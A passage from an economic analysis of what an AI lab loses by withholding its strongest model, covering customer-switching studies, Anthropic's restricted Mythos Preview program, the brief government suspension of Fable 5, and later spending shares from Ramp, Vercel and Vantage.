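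Elasticity describes how buyers respond to modest price changes, but a withheld model isn't available at any price. The revenue at stake when a lab withholds a model depends more on where its buyers go instead, which economists measure with diversion ratios. The Claude 3.7 launch showed where customers went when a better model appeared, but they were free to keep using their old models. None of these studies measured where customers go when a lab takes its best model away.

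### Did businesses move to the strongest model within weeks?

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, published the best-known evidence on business buyers. In June and July 2025 it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had changed provider. Menlo wrote that buyers choose performance over price and that "switching happens in weeks" when new models come out.

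Menlo's main example was Claude Sonnet 4, which had reached 45% of Anthropic's users within a month of release. Menlo also reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share had fallen from 83% to 16%, apparently over the same month. I suspect much of this fall happened earlier, since on OpenRouter the older model had already lost most of its share by late March, two months before Claude 4 came out.

Menlo had a financial interest in a report that named Anthropic the new leader among businesses. Fradkin also saw customers upgrading within a model family in OpenRouter's token counts, so that finding doesn't depend on Menlo. The 11% figure is less reliable because it represents only 16 or 17 people.

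Market share can also change a lot when few customers switch providers. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Over roughly the last six months of that period, spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year. More than half of the mid-2025 spending was therefore new, so a provider could lose much of its market share just by failing to win new projects.

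Some businesses did change provider for a better model. Willison (2024) quoted Menlo's 2024 survey, which reported that Anthropic's share had doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became state of the art. But when Menlo asked why organizations move to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. These answers are hard to reconcile with Menlo's claim a year later that performance, rather than price, drives the decision.

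Sonnet 4 was not Anthropic's strongest model, which is a bigger problem for the usual reading. Anthropic released it alongside Opus 4, which cost five times as much. The customers who upgraded quickly were choosing the newest version of Anthropic's second-best model, and they could have done so even if Opus 4 had never been on sale. Menlo's example suggests that a lab could keep many of its business customers with a good second-best model, as long as it keeps improving that model.

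OpenRouter's figures for late 2025 show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues scored models on a benchmark index, on which the best available model got more than 0.7. About 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Even in programming, the most demanding category, the average score was 0.51, and in translation it was 0.32. Token counts understate how much expensive models matter to revenue, but most of the work did not require the best available model.

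The claim about speed has better support. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier version was typically among an app's ten most-used models within a week of appearing on OpenRouter, and that its share within the app peaked after about four weeks. The full adjustment took longer and was about two-thirds complete after two months. Some customers hardly switched. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it at least occasionally in the fifth month. The MIT FutureTech group was surprised that so many users stayed with older models on a site where switching is so easy, and suggested that testing a replacement may be more burdensome than it appears.

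Large companies probably move even more slowly, because they have to test a new model on their own systems before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues expect this, but they had no data on negotiated contracts. The belief that these customers switch within weeks rested mainly on Menlo's 150 respondents, most of whom had stayed with the same provider.

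## Claude Mythos Preview: two months with the strongest model off general sale

From April 7 to June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale, a case the usage studies didn't cover. The model was well ahead of anything Anthropic sold to the public. About 50 organizations could use it, and Anthropic invited another 150 in the last week. Over the first several weeks, Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $30 billion to $47 billion, nearly all of it from weaker models.

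A lab can leave its top model unsold for a while and still grow very fast. It is harder to say how much faster Anthropic would have grown if it had sold Mythos, or how long it could have kept growing that fast without selling it.

### From the leak to the release

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) broke the story in Fortune on March 26. The draft described a new tier above Opus and "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

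Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), came on April 7 and introduced a program that would give Mythos Preview to organizations looking for security flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale, but it hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on an Opus model first.

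On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two differ only in their safeguards, as in the later 5.2 pair. Anthropic told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of roughly that strength, but lost access later in June, when the US government had Anthropic suspend Fable 5.

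The new models were also much cheaper than Mythos Preview. The table gives the cost of the same sample job as in earlier sections.

| Model | Who could buy it | Input / output, per million tokens | Sample bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants who had used up their free credits | $25 / $125 | $112.50 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants | $10 / $50 | $45.00 |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | $10 / $50 | $45.00 |
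| Opus 4.8 | Everyone | $5 / $25 | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Everyone | $5 / $30 | $25.00 |

### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic said in April that it was keeping Mythos Preview off general sale because it worried that attackers would use the model's skill at finding security flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

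Outside tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

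Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to LLM Stats, a site that tracks model releases. Cost may have been another motive. Anthropic's leaked draft called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release", The Decoder reported.

Others went further and inferred that Anthropic lacked the chips. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI told investors this. OpenAI's opinion is weak evidence by itself, because it was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors. But The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that some White House officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals.

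An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but was responding to a report about giving Mythos to more companies. A lab could easily have enough chips for another 70 companies and far too few for the general public.

There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity for general sale. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* described outages and tighter usage limits in April, when the company was selling only its existing models. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for just two weeks, and to restore it only when the company had enough capacity. The 60% price cut from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 also suggests that Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, as promised in the draft. The cut isn't proof, because Anthropic could have set the earlier price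 well above cost.

Anthropic probably had both motives. To the extent that a shortage of chips limited its sales, Anthropic gave up little revenue by withholding Mythos, because Opus customers were paying to use the same chips.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. The Decoder lists the US National Security Agency among the users.

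Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected over security and computing capacity, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. The government therefore had some influence over the program's size, so Anthropic's sales in May don't reflect its own decision alone. After several weeks of talks, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on June 2 that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join once they met its security requirements, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

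Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws and testing their own systems. They paid nothing at first, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a vendor's buying guide, warned that this rate was for program members and that Mythos had no public price. The rate is poor evidence of what the market would have paid, since most would-be buyers had no access and those with access had free credits to use first.

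Restricted sales can't have earned much in these nine weeks. Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures in ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B*. The $100 million in credits was a cost to Anthropic, but even if partners had used all the credits that quarter and paid cash for them, that would have been less than 1% of projected revenue.

A permanent program could earn more, but it would need very large customers. If all 200 organizations stayed and paid, each would have to spend an average of $23.5 million a year to bring in a tenth of Anthropic's $47 billion. Some large companies might spend that much. In April Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers spending over $1 million a year, but they came from a much larger customer base than Glasswing's. Two hundred customers at $1 million each would bring in $200 million, or 0.4% of $47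 billion.

Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Glasswing was not a sealed facility. Even the restriction on who could use the model may not have held. According to Axios, by late April Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorized people had used it. Using a model is a far smaller breach than stealing its weights, but a sealed facility is meant to prevent both.

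### Revenue while Mythos was off sale

Anthropic reported its annualised revenue several times in the first half of the year, and Willison (2026) collected the figures.

| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | more than $30 billion |
| Some time in May 2026 | more than $47 billion |

OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged in a leaked memo that Anthropic had overstated its figure by billions. Willison thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had made the numbers up, because it published them alongside its fundraising and lying to investors would be securities fraud. A company can still choose a flattering accounting method without lying. If Anthropic used the same method each time, the growth rate would be about right even if every figure was somewhat too high.

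Anthropic's growth in dollars did not slow after the Glasswing period began. Annualised revenue rose by $16 billion in the 53 days between the announcements of February 12 and April 6, or about $300 million a day. Anthropic (2026) said on May 28 that it had passed $47 billion earlier in the month, a rise of $17 billion in at most 52 days, or at least $325 million a day.

The change in percentage growth is less clear. Revenue was doubling about every seven weeks before April 6. Afterwards it was doubling every five and a half weeks if Anthropic passed $47 billion on May 1, or every eleven and a half if it did on May 28. With a range that wide, growth could have slowed moderately without the slowdown being detectable.

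More precise dates wouldn't show what Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos, because it hadn't sold the model before April 7 either. Comparing the weeks before and after the announcement shows only how customers reacted to learning that a better model existed and they couldn't have it, and they evidently did not leave in large numbers. If an April launch would have lifted annualised revenue to $55 billion by May, Anthropic lost $8 billion a year in sales, but the published figures would be the same.

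Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, according to a transcript published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei has access to the sales data, but he also had a reason to stress the sacrifice, since Anthropic sells itself partly on its caution. In the same interview he said that model quality matters most and that Anthropic had never relied on customers finding it hard to switch.

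Spring 2026 was an easy time for Anthropic to withhold a model, partly because its other models were about as good as anything customers could buy elsewhere. According to the newsletter handyai, Opus shared first place in April with models from OpenAI and Google on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, until GPT-5.5 moved ahead by three points. Anthropic also released two new Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, during the nine weeks, so the models customers could buy kept improving. A lab with a sealed facility would similarly try to keep improving what it sells, using derivative models.

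The Opus models weren't always ahead. In OpenAI's own benchmark results, which The Decoder reproduced, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 81.8% to 73.1% on the CyberGym security test and by 35.4% to 22.9% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. Some users also complained about Opus 4.7's bugs and higher token costs. Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway, which suggests that customers don't abandon a supplier as soon as a rival takes a small lead. This fits the usage studies, in which existing users mostly stayed and the losses came over the following months.

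Anthropic was also already growing quickly. By April 6, the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled in less than two months, according to Anthropic (2026). Companies that have just moved their engineers onto Claude often go on to use more of it. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time in data from Ramp, a payments company, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Most of those firms had presumably chosen Claude for the models already on sale.

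The chip shortage also makes the revenue figures harder to interpret. If Anthropic was selling nearly all the tokens it could produce, a moderate fall in demand would have shortened the queue without reducing revenue. The same figures from a lab with spare capacity would be stronger evidence that demand had held up.

The publicity about Mythos may also have helped. Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", and Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, had some sympathy with people who see its warnings that way. He still wrote that Fable, when it arrived, made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also advertises that it builds very good models, and some buyers may have picked Opus partly for that reason. A lab that withheld its best model without announcing it would not get this publicity. Nobody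 has measured the effect, and Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon was also attracting customers at about the same time.

We can also learn little from these nine weeks about what would happen if the strongest model were permanently off general sale. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell Mythos-class models eventually, so customers had a reason to wait.

### Did rivals force the release?

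Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model nine weeks after saying the class was too dangerous for general release. By then a rival had matched some of its abilities, so competition may have forced Anthropic to release the model, as it had hastened some earlier releases in the industry.

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on April 23 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*), sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. At the time of that announcement, Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. On April 30 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos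 on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

Mythos then pulled ahead again. In mid-May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish the institute's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower. The table shows these results alongside scores published by LLM Stats for the 2026 US mathematical olympiad.

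| Rival model | On sale | Test | Rival's result | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before April 7 | Math olympiad | 74.4% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | March | Math olympiad | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 23 | The Last Ones (reported April 30) | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 23 | The Last Ones (reported mid-May) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
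| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 23 | Cooling Tower (reported mid-May) | Not completed | 3 of 10 (newer version) |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos would still get six or more of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos remained ahead. Still, OpenAI had roughly matched the April version of Mythos in cybersecurity within about two weeks. None of these results shows a Google model close to Mythos.

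Rivals took longer to catch up in general ability. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went to the top of the Intelligence Index when Anthropic released them in June, so no public rival was ahead overall at that point. By September OpenAI was clearly ahead. In Anthropic's own published results, GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on seven of the ten benchmarks that list a score for both. OpenAI therefore passed Mythos Preview within about five months of its announcement, and perhaps sooner.

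Anthropic said it made the June release because its safeguards had improved. Separate AI systems would now detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to distil the model, and pass them to Opus 4.8 to answer. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident" in these guardrails.

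However, on June 2, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that general access would need very robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. The company seems unlikely to have built them in seven days.

The best explanation is probably that Anthropic accepted cruder safeguards than it had wanted. According to the June 2 post, safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, stopping attackers without getting in the way of legitimate security work. Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise. They sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that they would catch harmless requests. It said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Outside testers found no universal way around them in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the AI Security Institute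 made some progress toward one in a short trial.

Anthropic was in a hurry, perhaps partly because of competition. GPT-5.5 had taken first place in the public market. It had also weakened the safety case for waiting, since another company now had a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI had shown that a lab could sell such a model with strict guardrails and reserve a less restricted version for approved defenders, and Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, which gave it another reason to want its best product on the market.

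But the dates don't fit the stronger claim that rivals forced the release. On April 7, before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic said it would develop safeguards, try them on an Opus model, and then sell Mythos-class models widely. It broadly followed that plan. If it had been losing customers, it would have had reason to move sooner, but it waited 47 days after GPT-5.5 came out, and its revenue rose quickly in the meantime.

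The dates fit an explanation based on safeguards and capacity better. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic signed agreements for more computing power, including access to SpaceX's existing data centers. But the dates don't show whether the company was waiting in May for chips or for good enough safeguards.

Anthropic could probably have kept its strongest model off general sale somewhat longer, but not indefinitely on the same terms. If it had still been selling only Opus 4.8 in September, it would have been competing against GPT-6 Astra with a model weaker than Fable 5, and Astra was already beating Fable 5.1 on most tests. Any later Opus model would have had to make up that difference.

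## Claude Fable 5: launch, government suspension and sales after its return

Claude Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. Anthropic's revenue during the suspension might show how much a lab loses when it can't sell its best model. The model returned on July 1, 2026, and companies that handle business payments or route requests to AI models then published estimates of how much their customers spent on it.

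The government suspended Fable 5 too soon after its launch for the suspension to show much about demand. The sales figures are more useful, although they vary between samples. In the broadest sample, Fable accounted for about 11% of business spending on Claude models in its first month back, while the Opus models, which cost half as much, accounted for nearly two-thirds. In two samples with more software developers, Fable's share was a fifth in one and a third in the other.

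### Nineteen days off sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Most subscribers paid nothing extra at first because their plans included the model through June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

On the afternoon of June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for everyone. All other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and told customers it was working to restore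 access as soon as possible.

Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In late June they let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 they lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, noted that after its return Fable would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8.

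### What the suspension did to revenue

Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the government's order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, but the article gives no figure for June.

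Anthropic's stock-market filing doesn't show how large the hit to revenue was. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites the filing's revenue figure of $11.56 billion for April through June. A fair guess for May is a twelfth of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion. If April brought in $3.3 billion, June brought in $4.3 billion, and monthly growth slowed to 11% in June before rising to 25% in July. If April brought in only $2.9 billion, June brought in $4.7 billion, and growth was 21% in June and 14% in July, with no dip. Either April figure is possible because revenue was rising so fast that spring.

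We should expect the suspension to have caused a small dip in Anthropic's revenue growth. If Fable would have earned 11.4% of Anthropic's revenue, its later share of business spending, on each of the 18 days it was unavailable in June, the missing sales were worth about 7% of the month's revenue. If those customers instead used the same number of tokens on Opus 4.8, at half the price, Anthropic lost between 3% and 4%. The company was growing by about 18% a month, so a loss of that size would noticeably slow its growth without making revenue fall.

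Data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, gives a rough check on whether customers spent the money on Opus instead. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to models from many labs, and Vercel publishes monthly totals. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of launch Fable was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Spending on the gateway rose 27% in June even though Fable was unavailable for most of the month, but Anthropic's share fell from 65% to 61%. In July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), spending rose another 37% and Anthropic's share recovered to 65.1%.

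The table converts those percentages into amounts, with total spending in May set at 100.

| Spending on Vercel's gateway | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | not on sale | counted in the row below | 23 |
| Other Claude models | 65 | 77 | 90 |
| Other labs' models | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Total | 100 | 127 | 174 |

Spending on the other Claude models grew by 19% in June and 17% in July, so Fable's July sales seem to have added to Opus sales more than they replaced them. If so, Anthropic lost most of Fable's revenue while the model was suspended. The evidence for this is thin, though. Anthropic's share was also about 61% in April, before Fable launched, so a four-point swing could be ordinary variation. Spending on Opus might also have grown faster in July if Fable hadn't returned.

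### Why the suspension is a weak test

The June 2026 suspension is weak evidence of whether customers who depend on a lab's best model would leave if the lab withheld it. Fable had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Even on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, a new frontier model typically needed about four weeks to reach its peak share within an app, and a large company would barely have begun testing Fable. For most customers, the suspension meant going back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

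Anthropic had also promised to restore the model, and OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't arrive until July, so customers had no new OpenAI flagship to switch to in the meantime. Many of the people who had tried Fable were subscribers who weren't yet paying extra for it, so losing it wouldn't have reduced Anthropic's revenue unless they cancelled their whole plan.

The suspension could also have made June look worse than a planned withdrawal would have, because the government had just shown that it could switch off a Claude model overnight. A company negotiating a large contract might have hesitated over that risk, however good it thought Fable was. The forecasting company FutureSearch treated the ban mainly as this kind of supplier risk. When it updated its forecasts after the ban ended, its median valuation of Anthropic stayed near $1.1 trillion, while its pessimistic valuation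 recovered from about $627 billion toward $720 billion.

After Fable returned, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway was almost exactly what it had been before the ban, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned but was coming from different customers. These figures don't show that Anthropic lost its earlier customers, because the July count covers a whole month, which draws in many more teams than the four days counted in June. Every team that used Fable in June could have come back and still made up only a tenth of July's users.

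### Ramp's August figures

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for managing business spending, and one of its products tracks the tokens a firm buys from each model every day. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, published in August, used this data to measure business purchases of Fable 5 and Sol over the previous month.

| Model | Share of its lab's tokens | Share of its lab's spend |
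|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 23% |

Fable's revenue in July was about 75% of Sol's. Each Fable token cost about twice as much, so customers bought roughly three-eighths as many Fable tokens as Sol tokens.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, considered Fable the best model on the market and concluded that it had revealed "a new upper bound" on what businesses would spend on AI. The comparison with Sol is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Dividing a model's spend share by its token share gives its price relative to its lab's average. By this measure, Fable's buyers paid 1.9 times Anthropic's average price per token, while Sol's buyers paid slightly less than OpenAI's average. Sol's popularity is therefore a poor test of whether businesses will pay extra for the best model, because OpenAI hardly charged extra for Sol. Sol's closest match in price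 at Anthropic was Opus 4.8. Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, reported that a 20% cut had brought Sol down to $4 and $20, so it had previously cost $5 and $25, the same as Opus.

Ramp Economics Lab also says that the firms using its token-tracking product are somewhat more technical than Ramp's other customers, and that Fable's true share was therefore probably even lower. IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, adds that Ramp's customers are a small part of American business and tend to be smaller companies. Nobody knows whether large companies bought more or less Fable than these firms did. SaaStr notes that 1% of the firms on Ramp account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A few heavy users switching models could therefore move Fable's share by several points.

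#### Reconciling 11.4% with 8.0%

A second Ramp figure appears to contradict the first. In a post about the Financial Times article, Willison (2026) copied a list of ten Claude models with their shares of July spending, in which Fable was third with 8.0%. He described the list as a breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, but the ten shares add up to only 63.0%.

The percentages are almost certainly shares of spending on all labs' models, because other Claude models can't account for the missing 37%. The tenth model on the list has 0.7%, so filling the gap would take more than 50 further models of that size. According to SaaStr, Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp was 60.5% in a week of late October, close to the list's total of 63%. Ramp's comparison with Sol also supports this reading. If 11.4% of Anthropic's sales equalled three-quarters of 23% of OpenAI's, then Anthropic sold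 about one and a half times as much as OpenAI, or 60% of their combined total.

Fable's share of Anthropic's spend on this list is therefore 8.0 divided by 63.0, or 12.7%. The remaining difference from 11.4% is small enough that slightly different dates or late transactions could explain it. For example, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* mentions that the company raised its figure for July spending by its heaviest customers after more transactions came in.

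Once we correct the denominator, the list shows what Anthropic's customers were buying in place of Fable.

| Claude models, July 2026 | Share of all labs' spend | Share of Anthropic's spend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 44% |
| Other Opus models | 12.8% | 20% |
| Sonnet models | 13.2% | 21% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | 13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 2% |

Companies had never defaulted to the most powerful models as consistently as Hammond suggested in writing that Fable's slow start broke that pattern. In 2025 the customers who upgraded fastest were choosing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's second-best model at the time. By July 2026 they had moved up to Opus, the strongest Claude model on general sale until Fable arrived. Businesses were evidently willing to pay $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's top model, but when Fable arrived at $50, most of their spending stayed with existing models.

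### Higher figures from Vercel and Vantage

Fable did better on Vercel's gateway, where it accounted for 13.2% of all spending in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1%, so Fable made up about a fifth of Anthropic's share.

Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, found a much higher share. Its *Models by usage* (2026) covers the first two weeks of August and reports how many developers spent money on each model and how much they spent.

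| Model | Share of all spend | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6% | 10,570 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 3,224 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% | 6,809 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 13,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1,813 |

The six Claude models in Vantage's top ten make up 86% of the spending, so Fable accounted for about a third of the money going to Anthropic, nearly three times its share in Ramp's August figures.

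The samples contain different kinds of customers, which probably explains most of the gap. The average Fable user in Vantage's data spent about three times as much on Fable as the average Opus 5 user spent on Opus 5. Fable's price accounts for a factor of two, so its users also consumed more tokens. They were a small group of heavy spenders, and Fable's share in any sample depends on how many of them it includes. Vantage's list also features coding products such as Cursor and Composer, and Anthropic's 86% share of the spending suggests a sample with an unusual number of committed Claude users. Timing can't explain the gap, because Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 on July 24, which should have made Fable's share lower in August than in July.

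Vercel's customers are teams running applications, and coding agents are the largest use of its gateway by tokens. Anthropic received more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents through the gateway in July. Vercel values every request at list price, ignoring discounts, so Fable's actual share could be higher or lower than reported.

| Source | Period | Fable 5's share of all spend | Fable 5's share of Anthropic's spend |
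|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp Economics Lab | A month to early August | not given | 11.4% |
| Ramp's list, copied by Willison | July | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Vercel | July | 13.2% | 20% |
| Vantage | August 1 to 14 | 28.4% | 33% |

Ramp is probably the best guide to businesses in general, because its customers work in many industries and its figures are based on what they spent. Vantage is a better guide to engineering teams that use AI heavily. None of the four figures covers consumer subscriptions, and all of them may leave out the largest companies, which negotiate their own contracts with Anthropic.

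Even at the lowest share, 11.4%, Fable would have been earning about $7.4 billion a year if that share applied to all of Anthropic's July revenue. At Vantage's 33%, the figure would be about $21 billion. Most commentators treated Fable as a disappointment because it cost so much to develop and investors had hoped for more, but a lab could reasonably be reluctant to give up a product with that much revenue.

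### Why customers didn't buy more of it

The analysts and investors Hammond interviewed mostly blamed the price and the fact that older models could already do most of what businesses needed. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier".

Fable's extra cost in use was smaller than its price per token suggests, at least for some kinds of work. When Anthropic launched the model, one of its product heads said early customers were spending less per task because Fable needed fewer attempts. Independent tests only partly support this. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Fable cost $2.75 per task and Opus 5 cost $2.03, a premium of 35%, while Fable's list price is 100% higher. On CursorBench, a coding test, Fable cost $17.32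 per task against $8.23 for Opus 5 and scored only half a point higher. Businesses spend the most on coding, and the CursorBench results would give a manager little reason to pay for Fable.

Kharazian made his point about price more carefully in September than in August. He told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that businesses were still willing to pay high prices but judged them against the other products on the market, and that mid-tier products "are also really good". Some firms had set company-wide defaults that steered employees to cheaper models, so an engineer who wanted Fable might not have been free to choose it.

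If this is right, demand for a top model depends on how far ahead it is of the next one down, and Fable's 11% partly reflects how good Opus 4.8 was. A lab with a weaker second model would get more of its revenue from its top one, and would lose more by withholding it.

#### Data retention and rerouting

Some customers may have wanted Fable but been unable to use it because Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, a condition that did not apply to Opus 5. A law firm or hospital that has promised clients that no supplier will store their information can't accept those terms at any price. Kharazian told Hammond that the retention rules, which the Financial Times attributed to the Trump administration, had held back adoption, but neither of them estimated by how much.

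Fable's safeguards were another obstacle because they passed many harmless requests to Opus 4.8, especially in biology and chemistry and, after July 1, in ordinary coding. Customers whose requests were regularly rerouted had little reason to choose Fable over Opus 4.8. If a billing system recorded the rerouted requests under Opus, Fable's share of tokens and spending would also understate how much customers had intended to use it.

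Most subscription plans excluded Fable or restricted its use, which gave subscribers another reason to look elsewhere. Some worry about another government ban also remained, although Hammond's sources thought that by late August it mattered less than price and performance.

These obstacles all kept Fable's sales below what businesses would have paid for its capability alone. But Anthropic added the safeguards because the model was dangerous, and a lab selling an equally capable model in future might face similar conditions. Sales with the restrictions in place are therefore a more realistic estimate of what a lab would give up by withholding such a model.

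#### Opus 5

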